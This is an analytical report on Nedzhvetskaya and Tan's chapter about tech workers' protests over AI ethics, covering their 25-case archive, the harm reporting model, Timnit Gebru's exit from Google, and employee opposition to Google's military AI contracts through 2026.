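# Nedzhvetskaya and Tan on tech workers' collective action over AI ethics

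## The chapter and the archive behind it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) largely decide for themselves what to build and whom to sell it to. In the 2010s, some of their workers began to dispute those decisions publicly by signing open letters, refusing assignments, striking and suing. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2024), by Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, is a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* on how such disputes arise and on what grounds workers claim a say in the decisions. Workers may claim it because they suffer the harm, made the product or know the system firsthand. The evidence is 25 protests from 2010 to 2020, drawn from Collective Action in Tech, a public database of protests by technology workers that Nedzhvetskaya and Tan had built.

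The handbook surveys AI governance, a field concerned with the rules and institutions that might keep AI from doing harm. Researchers in the field had written a great deal about states, companies and international organisations but relatively little about employees, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan set out to fill that gap. They observe that codes of AI ethics often list workers among the people with a stake in preventing harm, but that how far a worker can act on that stake depends on the worker's position. Companies that produce AI had by then opened internal AI ethics divisions where staff could report problems, and sometimes this worked. The chapter covers cases where workers and managers could not agree on what counted as a problem, or on what to do about it, and the workers turned to collective action.

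### The authors and the dates

Tan worked as a software engineer at Microsoft before starting a doctorate at MIT, according to MIT's profile of JS Tan. In early 2022 MIT Technology Review, in *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers*, credited Tan with the original idea for the archive and reported that Tan had helped organise workers inside Microsoft. Four of the chapter's 25 protests took place there. Nedzhvetskaya was a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley, in early 2022. Tan and Nedzhvetskaya (2020) write in *Collective Action in Tech* that the archive aims to supply data on organising, find the connections between separate efforts and help "to build worker power in tech". The people who chose what to record, and how to sort it, were on the protesters' side, though this does not make the entries false, since each is backed by a press report.

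Nedzhvetskaya appears to publish now as Natalia Luka, though this is an inference from matching biographies. Tech Policy Press's profile of Luka, which does not mention the name Nedzhvetskaya, describes a Berkeley sociologist who co-founded Collective Action in Tech and held fellowships at the Jain Family Institute and Berkeley's Center for Technology, Society, and Policy. Both institutions funded the research for the chapter. Luka also wrote a later article about labour activism in the industry, *Unlikely Organizers* (2025), with Tan and Emily Mazo.

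Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021) released the chapter as a preprint on 5 August 2021. Oxford University Press had opened the online edition of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2022) by February 2022 and added chapters one at a time, ahead of print, so the chapter appeared online sometime between then and April 2024, when the hardback came out. The chapter is number 30 of 49 in the publisher's contents list, in a section on governance "from the ground up". The University of California's repository dates it 19 April 2024. The 2024 date can mislead, because that version has the same method and figures as the preprint, and the last protest it covers took place in December 2020, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT.

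### Who counts as an AI worker, and what counts as a harm

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan define an AI worker as any employee or contractor of an institution that produces or uses AI systems, including universities and non-profit organisations as well as companies. They distinguish designers from trainers. Designers, such as researchers and programmers, design, build or apply an AI system or the infrastructure around it. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan also classify as designers the Microsoft employees who in October 2018 asked their company not to bid for JEDI, a cloud-computing contract with the US Department of Defense.

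Trainers supply an AI system with data, do by hand what the system cannot do, or work under its direction. They include people who take jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and rideshare drivers, who provide data as they work and take instructions from an app. The definition excludes consumers, such as people who type queries into a search engine. They also supply data, but get only the use of the product in return.

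Critics of this division, among them Sareeta Amrute, have pointed out that an algorithm depends on the trainers' labour as much as on the designers' code. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan agree, but keep the two terms because the labour market values the two groups differently and employers treat them accordingly, often along existing lines of class, race, gender and nationality. The distinction is therefore more about rank than function. It is useful in the chapter because trainers are more likely to be subject to an algorithm, and so more likely to protest as its victims.

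AI ethicists, the third group, study AI systems for the harm they may do, as Timnit Gebru did while co-leading Google's Ethical AI team. They go to their own conferences and know their counterparts at other companies and universities, but those on a company's payroll are still employees who have to prove useful to their employer. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan compare them to company lawyers, who also work for the firm but within a legal code that the firm did not write. Ethicists have no code of comparable force to invoke. A company that hires an ethicist gains legitimacy for its products and controls how anyone may use the ethicist's expertise to criticise them.

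"Harm" has a narrower meaning in the chapter than in ordinary speech. It means a damaging effect on people that arises even when a system works as its makers intended, because people disagree about what is safe or fair. One example is the dispatch software of Ele.me and Meituan, the two largest food delivery platforms in China. Its makers say that it shortens delivery times. Couriers have shown that, to get them there on time, the apps send them along dangerous routes, such as the wrong way down a one-way street. The software is working as intended, but the companies and the couriers disagree about how much danger is acceptable for faster delivery, and better engineering alone will not settle that.

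Nedzhvetskaya and Tan do not always keep to this definition of "harm". To argue that workers know the systems best, they draw on the error-prone software of a 1980s missile defence programme and the literature on AI accidents, both of which concern systems that fail. The argument may well hold for accidents too, but it then covers more than harm as they defined it.

### How the archive was made

To find protests, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan searched NexisUni, a news database, for articles on the computing and information technology industry in which a term for collective action appeared within 25 words of a term for employment. The collective action terms included "protest", "petition", "strike", "open letter", "boycott" and "lawsuit", as well as very common words like "letter" and "discuss". The employment terms were "employee", "worker", "contract" and "labor". They kept the archive up to date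 with Google Alerts and with help from organisers in the industry and reporters who covered it. A search this broad returns many articles unrelated to protest, so they did most of the selecting with three tests.

An event had to be collective. At least two employees had to see themselves as a group with a shared cause, and the cause had to matter to a broader public, meaning people who neither worked at the company nor had a financial tie to it, as shareholders and customers do. A grievance that did not meet this test on its own could still qualify if the group tied it to a public cause, as when workers protested on behalf of a colleague they believed the company had fired for an earlier protest.

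There also had to be evidence that the group had tried to make its case to people outside it, whether other employees or the public. A lawsuit qualified if a court had granted it class action status or if it led to further collective action. Anything management had started did not qualify.

The last test was whether the people involved were tech workers, defined as anyone who worked in the technology industry or had done so within the past year. The industry included online retailers and social media companies but not digital media or video games. Academics who study technology also counted, as did students and interns preparing to enter the industry. This is why the chapter includes both petitions by university researchers and strikes by couriers.

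By the end of 2020 the archive held more than 300 actions. For the chapter, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan kept only the 25 that directly mentioned or involved AI. These could be protests against the use of an AI technology, against the use of AI to manage the protesters themselves, or over who governs AI in the workplace. They excluded the best-known tech protest of the decade, the Google walkout of November 2018, because it had nothing to do with AI. It followed the news that Google had paid $90 million to a departing executive accused of sexual misconduct.

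### The 25 protests

The chapter lists the protests in a table but does not total them by employer or form. The totals below were counted from that table for this report.

| Institution named | Protests | With an open letter | Other forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 7 | 6 | 1 internal protest |
| Amazon | 5 | 3 | 2 new platforms for Mechanical Turk workers |
| Microsoft | 4 | 4 | none |
| Facebook | 3 | 2 | 1 internal protest |
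| Academic institutions | 3 | 3 | none |
| Instacart, Uber, Chinese delivery platforms | 3 | 1 | 1 lawsuit, 1 set of strikes |
| Total | 25 | 19 | 6 |

Open letters are the most common form of protest, and four American companies account for 19 of the 25 protests. The earliest was in February 2013, and 21 took place from 2018 to 2020. Trainers took part in ten, five of them without any designers. The other fifteen involved only designers, ethicists or both. Where reported, participation ranges from nine Google engineers who refused to build a security feature to 5,000 signatures against Project Maven, Google's work for the Pentagon on drone imagery. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan give only one total themselves, which is that ten of the protests opposed specific corporate contracts, but they do not list those ten.

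Some of these numbers depend on what Nedzhvetskaya and Tan counted as one event. The Chinese couriers have a single row in the table, which covers at least 45 strikes in 2019. If each strike had its own row, the table would have 69 entries, and strikes by trainers would make up about two thirds of them. The table would then no longer suggest that AI protest is mostly a matter of well-paid engineers writing letters.

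Four of the letters came from people who were not challenging their own employer. Academics elsewhere called for a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, which they believed was developing AI weapons. A group of researchers asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to the police. Another group asked the tech industry not to use AI in ways that worsen the climate crisis, and a fourth asked for the withdrawal of a forthcoming publication on predicting criminality from images. These people meet the archive's criteria for tech workers, but their letters are weak evidence for a theory of what happens inside a workplace.

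The link to AI is also weak in some cases. In October 2020 Facebook employees and contractors petitioned for hazard pay for content moderators, who had to return to the office during the pandemic. The moderators may count as trainers, since they make the judgements that automated filters cannot, but the petition concerned pay and the risk of infection.

### Weak points in the data

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan acknowledge the archive's main bias. They searched only in English and recorded only actions that a news publication had reported, and newspapers have their own regional and political leanings. Of all the actions in the archive through 2020, 72% took place in the United States, in Canada or online, and including Europe raises the share to 84%. Seven American companies (Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Lyft, Microsoft and Uber) account for 58%. The AI protests are even more concentrated, with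 20 of the 25 involving one of those seven. To counter this bias, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan invited the public to submit entries, which were more likely to come from other countries and smaller firms. But these submissions made up only about 5% of the archive, too few to shift the balance much.

The chapter's introduction places the 25 protests in the "U.S. AI industry", but the data are broader. The couriers were striking against Chinese platforms in China, the boycott targeted a South Korean university, and the Uber case concerned British drivers in a Dutch court. The table covers AI protests reported by the English-language press, mostly at American companies.

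A deeper limit is that the archive depends on news coverage. If a company quietly fixes a harm that an engineer reports, or a manager buries a complaint and nobody pursues it, no journalist writes about it and nothing enters the archive. The 25 cases therefore cannot show how often internal reporting works or what share of disputes end in protest. This affects the chapter less than it might, because Nedzhvetskaya and Tan use the cases to model how protest comes about and do not estimate rates from them. But the cases could not support a claim that companies usually ignore their workers.

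The table also cannot show which protests worked. It has columns for the date, the institution, the form of action, the number of people, their claims and their type, but none for the result. One row mentions what a company did next. Microsoft banned the use of its facial recognition software the month after employees wrote a letter demanding an end to its contract with the Seattle police, but the table does not show that the letter caused the ban.

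### The archive after 2020

The archive kept growing for a time and reached 506 actions. MIT Technology Review reported that the number of actions fell in 2021 as workers put their effort into unions, which take far longer to organise than a letter; twelve tech unions formed that year, more than in any year before. Tan and Nedzhvetskaya's published definition of the tech industry still excluded gaming, but the entries for 2022 include a walkout and a new union at the video game company Activision Blizzard. In *What Tech Workers Talk about When They Talk about Collective Action*, Anonymous and Chau matched the archive's entries to discussions on an online forum. They planned to contribute more than a hundred improvements to the archive, so its counts are best read as approximate.

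The newest entry in the archive's public repository, a walkout by Amazon warehouse workers in Minnesota, dates from 29 April 2022. According to a notice there, the maintainers have moved the database to another system. Civic Tech Field Guide's entry for the *Collective Action in Tech Archive*, last modified in July 2026, lists the project as "put to rest", still at 506 actions. The organisation, Collective Action in Tech, continues and now describes itself as an organising and research project against the power of the tech and AI industry. Tan is one of its seven maintainers. By August 2026, Tan and another maintainer, Clarissa Redwine, had written a book on worker resistance in the industry, according to The Nation's *How Mass Layoffs Changed Working in Tech* (2026).

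## The chapter's account of how a reported harm becomes a protest

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan use the protests to model what happens inside a company after someone notices that an AI system is hurting people. They call this the harm reporting process and divide it into identification, a governance decision and a response. Earlier research, they write, mostly dealt with identification, giving practitioners frameworks for spotting harms. They add two later steps to show where power lies.

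### From identification to response

Workers usually identify a harm during their ordinary work, while ethicists do so through an audit or a research study. Trainers are often the first to notice, because an algorithm directs their work and they feel its effects. People can identify a harm before any damage occurs, as Microsoft employees did when they objected to the JEDI bid, or years afterward, as Uber drivers did when they sued over automated firings. Sometimes journalists identify the harm before the staff do. Managers could in theory do so too, but Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found no instance in their archive, which is to be expected because it records protests.

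Managers normally control the governance decision, which settles what the company will do about the harm. They ask whether the company already has a framework that covers the case, and they may consult the ethicists. Conflict arises when admitting the harm would threaten a profitable product, because managers must then choose between their duty to shareholders and the field's ethical standards. The ten protests against specific contracts arose from such conflicts. The two obligations can also coincide if managers fear that a scandal would cost more than the product earns.

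Protest can change how a company makes these decisions. Google published its AI Principles after months of internal protest over Project Maven. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan cite this as a case of managers formalising ethics review because protest had cast doubt on their legitimacy. They add that written principles do not make internal oversight independent unless the organisation also changes.

The response is simple when everyone agrees and a framework exists. The ethicists diagnose the harm and prescribe a treatment, trainers relabel data or collect it differently, and designers alter the product. But managers may reject the diagnosis or reclassify the harm. Staff may also find the treatment too small for the problem. Workers can then act alone, for example as whistleblowers, or together.

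Managers seldom need collective action, because they have enough power to act individually. Workers get part of their power from numbers, since a group can claim to represent more than one person's opinion. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan expect workers to act collectively when other means of influence have failed or never existed, even though they risk retaliation. Protesters can reopen either of the earlier steps by disputing whether something is a harm or what managers decided to do about it.

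The early steps also constrain the later ones. For instance, a delivery company that blamed its couriers' accidents on careless riding would respond with training rather than changes to its dispatch software.

### Why an overruled ethicist has to act as a worker

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan explain the hiring of ethicists with an idea from the sociology of professions, that expertise is a claim to jurisdiction over a field of knowledge. Organisations value experts most where the facts alone do not settle a question. AI ethics raises many such questions, and ethicists offer moral judgement on them as well as technical knowledge. Their moral judgement lends legitimacy to a company's products. An outside critic could also supply such judgement, but the company could not choose the critic's topics or hold back the findings.

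An ethicist has no legal code to invoke, so they keep that jurisdiction only as long as managers respect it. Once managers overrule the diagnosis, the ethicist can only do what any other employee can, such as complain, resign or organise.

### Timnit Gebru and Google

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru in late 2020 went through all three steps. Gebru, then co-lead of the company's Ethical AI team, had written a paper on the risks of large language models with several Google colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises a draft. According to the draft, training the models used a lot of electricity, and the benefits went mostly to wealthy organisations while climate change hit poor communities hardest. The training data were too large to document or to check properly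 for racist and sexist language. The models also drew research effort away from systems that might understand language, and their fluent text made it easy to deceive people. Google had a direct interest in the subject because BERT, one such model, helped power its search engine.

Google decided that the paper should not appear under the company's name. Gebru and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, each described what happened in an email to colleagues, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces both. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Her manager's manager then told her, at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, to retract it within about a week. She could hear the criticisms only if her manager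 read them to her from a confidential document, and she could not learn who had written them. She wrote that she answered in detail and that the only reply was a second order to retract.

Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers then found that it ignored relevant research, including work on more efficient models and on reducing bias.

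The complaint about missing research looks weak. The draft cited 128 works, and MIT Technology Review found that the draft mentioned efforts to shrink the models and measure their bias, though it called them insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The complaint about the deadline is harder to dismiss. Both accounts may be accurate, since researchers can give early notice of a paper and circulate it among colleagues but still submit the finished text late for review.

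Gebru then set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone it had consulted. Google refused. Dean called her departure a resignation. Gebru said that Google had fired her, and that she had only asked to discuss a leaving date after her holiday. According to the television station KVIA, she later clarified that nobody had told her outright that she was fired. Google had accepted her resignation at once, saying that her email to colleagues was unfit for a manager. In that email, she had advised them to stop writing internal documents about diversity, because these changed nothing, and to think about what outside pressure was possible.

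Within two days of Gebru announcing her exit on 2 December, more than 1,400 people had signed an open letter supporting her, nearly 600 of them Google employees, according to Kahn's *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (2020). The signatories called her removal "unprecedented research censorship" (WGBH, 2020). Nedzhvetskaya and Tan record 2,695 signatures. That figure seems to cover Google staff only, since WCLK's *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted* (2020) reported that over 2,600 employees had signed by mid-December.

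On 16 December the Ethical AI team sent its own demands to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. They wanted Google to bring Gebru back at a higher level, Dean to apologise to her, and Megan Kacholia, the vice president they held responsible for firing her, to be removed from their reporting line. They also asked managers to stop calling her exit a resignation, to take training on race and not to punish her supporters. They wrote that "the legitimacy of the field as a whole" was at stake (quoted in Fortune, 2020). Nedzhvetskaya and Tan argue that companies hope to gain legitimacy by employing ethicists.

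Google made some concessions in February 2021, though Gebru did not return. It put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, who, according to Grant and Bass (2021), would still report to Dean. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reported that the company had finished an internal inquiry into Gebru's exit but would not say what it had found. Google promised to tie the pay of vice presidents and above partly to diversity goals, to simplify the approval of research papers and to handle sensitive departures differently. Dean told staff he was sorry that the company had not acted with more sensitivity. As NDTV noted, he did not apologise to Gebru directly and left open whether the ethics team could criticise technologies that Google sells.

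On the day of Dean's apology, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies (Fortune, 2021). An unnamed source told Axios that she had been using automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Samy Bengio, who had managed both women, resigned in April, according to *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021).

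Google has since retreated from some of its diversity commitments. In February 2025 it dropped some of its diversity hiring targets (Liedtke, *Google scraps diversity hiring goals*, 2025). Insurance Journal (2025) found that Google's parent company had also cut a diversity pledge that had appeared in its annual filing since 2021.

Google seems to have tightened its control over publication. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites a Financial Times report, based on accounts from seven current and former scientists, that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, was vetting papers more strictly. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, some of the researchers said the laboratory had held back work showing that Google's models were weaker than others.

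The case fits the model but complicates its middle step, which covers both what to do about a harm and whether an employee may describe it in public. Managers can decide one without deciding the other. Google's managers ruled on a paper about language models but never publicly ruled on whether the models were harmful. Most of their concessions concerned hiring, departures and the approval of papers, and none addressed the risks that Gebru and her colleagues had described.

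### Three grounds for a say

Workers who challenge a decision have to explain why they should have a say in it. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan find three kinds of answer in the protests. The first is subjection, meaning that the workers suffer the harm themselves. The clearest case is the Chinese couriers, who say the dispatch systems pass the burden of faster delivery on to them. Their strikes in 2019 were about pay and a change in how the apps calculated distance, so some were only indirectly protests against the algorithm.

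Other workers claim control over the product of their labour because they made all or part of it and feel responsible for its use. Most examples are engineers, but Nedzhvetskaya and Tan also describe a group of trainers who labelled photographs of home interiors. Some of the pictures showed people naked or changing clothes. The labellers objected on an internal message board that these people might not know they were being watched, and that the work might be unethical. Their labels would help determine what an AI system learned, which gave them a stake in the result even though they had written none of its code.

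The third claim rests on proximate knowledge, which workers gain by working closely with a system. In 1986, for example, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility wrote to President Reagan about the software for "Star Wars", the planned American defence against ballistic missiles. Fourteen employees of the telephone company AT&T and thirty outside computer scientists argued that the software would be too error-prone to run responsibly. They wrote that large programs always contain bugs, that nobody could fully test one of this size, and that its parts depended on each other so closely that a small mistake could spread quickly. The system did not use AI, but Nedzhvetskaya and Tan see the same weakness in machine learning.

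Nedzhvetskaya and Tan do not total the claims in their table of protests, so the counts below are this report's. They add up to more than 25, the number of protests, because seven protests made more than one claim.

| Claim | All 25 protests | The 10 involving trainers | The 15 without trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of one's labour | 15 | 2 | 13 |
| Subjection | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Proximate knowledge | 8 | 4 | 4 |

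The table divides trainers from designers more sharply than the chapter's text suggests. Workers claimed subjection in every protest that involved trainers, including all five by trainers alone, but in only one of the others. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan write that both kinds of worker may claim control over the product of their labour, but in the table trainers do so only twice, both times alongside designers. The table omits the photo labellers, who would be the best evidence for their point.

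Protests rarely rely on proximate knowledge alone. The only one that did was the academics' letter against a study on predicting criminality from images, and the academics were criticising other people's work. The "Star Wars" letter drew largely on its writers' general experience of software. Both letters are better examples of expertise than of closeness to a particular system.

### Objections to the model

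Nedzhvetskaya and Tan illustrate their model with the same protests they used to build it. Its main prediction is that workers organise once other means have failed. Testing this would also require cases in which other means failed and nobody organised, because people were afraid, found no allies or left. Without such cases, the model describes a route to protest but does not explain why workers take it.

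Research that does not start from protests suggests that many harms never lead to a dispute. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers who worked with generative AI and surveyed another 303 people in similar jobs. Natalia Luka, who is probably Nedzhvetskaya under a later name, co-led the study. Engineers and ethicists tend to see product managers as deciding whether a product ships, but those in the study saw themselves as upholding standards their superiors had set.

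Many workers were unsure what responsible use of AI required, or thought it was somebody else's job. They could take easy steps on their own, such as reviewing a team's work or protecting private data, but they needed management's support to run an audit or delay a launch. Some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely where leaders were committed and the company had principles.

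These are self-reports, and a manager has an obvious reason to place the responsibility higher up. Still, the reports complicate the model in two ways. The manager who hears a complaint may have little power to act on it, so "management" is not a single actor. There are also many outcomes between a smooth internal process and an open protest, in which employees make small repairs and leave the bigger problem alone.

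The coding of the claims is another weakness. The same two people defined the categories and assigned the protests to them, and they report no written coding rules or check by an independent coder. Some of their choices are debatable. They put the Microsoft employees who opposed the Seattle police contract under subjection because those employees had witnessed or suffered police violence at protests, although the violence came from officers and not from an AI system. They did not put the Ethical AI team's letter under subjection, although the team complained of "toxicity" towards people of colour at Google. Moving a few entries would not erase the gap between trainers and designers, but it could easily change the ranking of subjection and proximate knowledge.

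A good reason to speak also does not give workers the right to decide. An engineer who knows how a targeting system fails should be heard, but that knowledge does not settle whether a country should use the system. Voters and the people it targets also have claims, and neither group works for the company. Having built the system does not settle the question either, and engineers on the same project may disagree. Subjection is morally the strongest ground, but workers share it with everyone else the system harms. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan mostly describe these claims without defending them, so the objection applies less to their model than to anyone who would use it to argue for a workers' veto.

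### Arbitrators from outside

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan defend a better way to handle dissent. When a system is so complex that no one fully understands it, the people closest to it may be the only ones who can give warning in time, and they need some freedom to act on what they see. Other scholars have designed channels for dissent, based on democratic consensus-building, that companies could use when developing and deploying AI. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan argue that such channels cannot work properly under the control of a single institution, because it will put its own goals before society's. Outside arbitrators would have to set the terms and enforce what the parties agree, and where there are none, collective action takes their place.

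Gebru's case supports the argument, since the executives who rejected her paper also decided whether to meet her conditions. But the chapter does not specify who would appoint the arbitrators or what powers they would have. These questions are hard if harms are, by definition, matters of safety and fairness on which reasonable people disagree, because an arbitrator would have no settled answer to apply and would need some authority to choose between values.

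Others have made more specific proposals. After Gebru's exit, the employee group Google Walkout for Change urged Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections in AI research, VentureBeat reported. The group also asked academic conferences to reject papers edited by corporate lawyers and sponsorship from companies that retaliate against ethics researchers. Hess describes a plan to give every workplace a monitor who would advise employees on AI safety and help them report problems. Commissions of labour and management would negotiate minimum safety standards for a whole industry, and the monitors would enforce them. No single employer could set the standards alone, but employers as a group would still be one of the two sides negotiating them.

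## Google's military AI contracts, from Project Maven to 2026

The 2018 campaign against Project Maven drew more signatures than any other protest in the chapter's table. In response, Google dropped the contract and promised not to build weapons. In 2026, it signed a much broader agreement with the Pentagon over its employees' objections.

### The protest of 2018

In April 2017 the US Department of Defense set up a team to speed up the military's use of machine learning. As part of that effort, it hired Google to build software that recognises objects in drone images. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, Fortune, 2026) describes the analysis of drone footage as a step in the military's targeting work. The contract was worth $9 million, according to *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022).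 That was very little for Google, but many people saw Project Maven as a trial run for JEDI, a $10 billion cloud contract.

Employees leaked information about Maven to the press and signed an open letter after the news came out, according to a paper summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. They asked Google to cancel the contract and to state publicly that it would "never build tech for war". The letter had 4,000 signatures according to Boag and colleagues and 5,000 according to Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, perhaps because they used counts from different dates. In April 2018 executives debated the contract in front of the staff with some of the employees who had written the petition, but this did not calm the staff. Several employees resigned.

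An influential group of nine software engineers went further than signing and refused to build an "air gap", a physical separation between the machines holding government data and all of Google's other machines. Managers had assigned them the job, and colleagues came to call them the Group of Nine. Google needed the air gap to compete for secure government work, and without it would have been at a serious disadvantage against Amazon and Microsoft in bidding for defence contracts. According to Boag and colleagues, the company did not want to alienate these engineers or work around them.

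In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the Maven contract the following year. A week later it published its AI Principles, in which it ruled out weapons and other technologies mainly meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

The order of events makes it likely that the protest caused both decisions. It doesn't show which part of the protest mattered most, because the leak, the petition, the resignations and the refusal all came within a few months. The refusal's influence is the easiest to explain, since the nine engineers withheld something Google needed for future contracts, while the petition's signers expressed their views to managers. This explanation is an inference, because none of these accounts records how the executives decided.

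In the chapter's model, the Maven protesters acted mainly as people whose work would go into the product, and they challenged a governance decision that managers had already made. They changed both that decision and the rules for later ones. The chapter's preprint credits them only with changing the rules. It does not mention that Google gave up the contract, which was the more direct result and is better evidence that workers can reverse a particular decision.

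### What became of the two concessions

After Google withdrew from Project Maven, Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone analysis, as Nolan reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). The protesters had kept their own work out of the project, at least for a time, but had not stopped the Pentagon from getting the software.

Google continued to sell to governments while its AI Principles were in force. In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to Israeli public bodies. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the companies are not allowed to shut the service down or deny it to particular parts of the Israeli government. Google has said that the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military uses, but leaked training materials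 showed that Israel's defence ministry could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking. In 2024, TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter that year asking Google to drop its military contracts, which they believed broke the company's own AI rules.

In February 2025 Google revised its AI Principles and removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public website, less than seven years after making it. Google had written the pledge alone and needed no one else's approval to delete it, which supports the chapter's point that written principles do not by themselves make oversight independent.

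### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

A year later, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, raised the question again. Anthropic wanted its military contract to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use" and was seeking similar terms from Google and from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Google and OpenAI employees responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, which would work only as long as none of them knew the others' positions, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. They wanted both companies to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

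By 28 February, 573 Google and 93 OpenAI employees had signed the open letter, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). By 10 March the total was nearly 900. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits. Dean, who had defended Google's handling of Timnit Gebru's paper in 2020, was sympathetic this time. He and more than 30 other Google and OpenAI employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government.

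Anthropic was suing because the Trump administration had punished it for refusing, by cancelling its contracts and labelling it a "supply-chain risk", a designation previously used only for foreign companies. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

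When news leaked in April that Google was about to sign, about 600 employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the letter openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The employees asked Google to reject all classified work, going further than the two limits on military use requested in the February letter. They argued that nothing less could guarantee that the company would not become associated with serious harm.

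Google signed anyway in late April. Nolan reported that the agreement allows the Pentagon to use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". It says only that the models "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight and control. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought the terms also required Google to remove technical safeguards that prevent a lawful use. He also thought OpenAI's contract gave stronger protection against some kinds of domestic surveillance, although OpenAI had published less of its text.

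Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many employees did not know about the agreement because the company had never clearly told them that it was negotiating it or had signed it. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures.

On 1 May the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Some reports count seven because officials added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). Officials did not disclose the contracts' value, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026).

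In their chapter, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan do not consider the problem that secrecy creates. Workers can claim a say over a system because they know it closely, but Google's engineers cannot see what Gemini does on a classified network. They could and did object to the contract beforehand, but they are unlikely to notice a harm once the system is in use.

### Resignations and a union

Several employees left over the military work. In June, René Mayrhofer, who had a leading role in Android security, told colleagues he hoped management would find its moral compass again, according to Stenlund's *Google-chef lämnar i protest* (2026).

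Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, had spent months trying to prevent the agreement. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July, he recounts that senior managers insisted Google would not give in. He appealed to Dean over lunch and wrote to the chief executive. He had also drafted limits for government contracts in his own time, but he says they were never evaluated. After Google signed, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that the AI Principles "haven't changed".

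Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October and spoke to the BBC. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) carries the BBC's 21 October report in Chinese. Kirsch thought Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified use. He said the company seemed unable to veto what the Pentagon did with its AI and seemed to know little about how the Pentagon was deploying it. Google replied that it reviews all public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes checking them against its AI Principles. It added that staff have safe channels for raising concerns and that it forbids retaliation. The revised Principles still call for human oversight and respect for international law, so Google can cite them in support of contracts that the 2018 version might have excluded.

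Liguori had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon agreement became public and used up sick leave and holiday until she formally resigned on 20 October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Earlier, a senior manager had refused her request to discuss Project Nimbus at a team meeting. She told Breese that Google also deleted links she had posted to news articles about Nimbus if they contained the word "genocide".

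Liguori's contract barred her from disparaging Google for the rest of her life, but she spoke to the press anyway. In early November, an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. This quick concession, like most of those that followed Gebru's exit, concerned how Google treats its critics. It did not change the company's military contracts.

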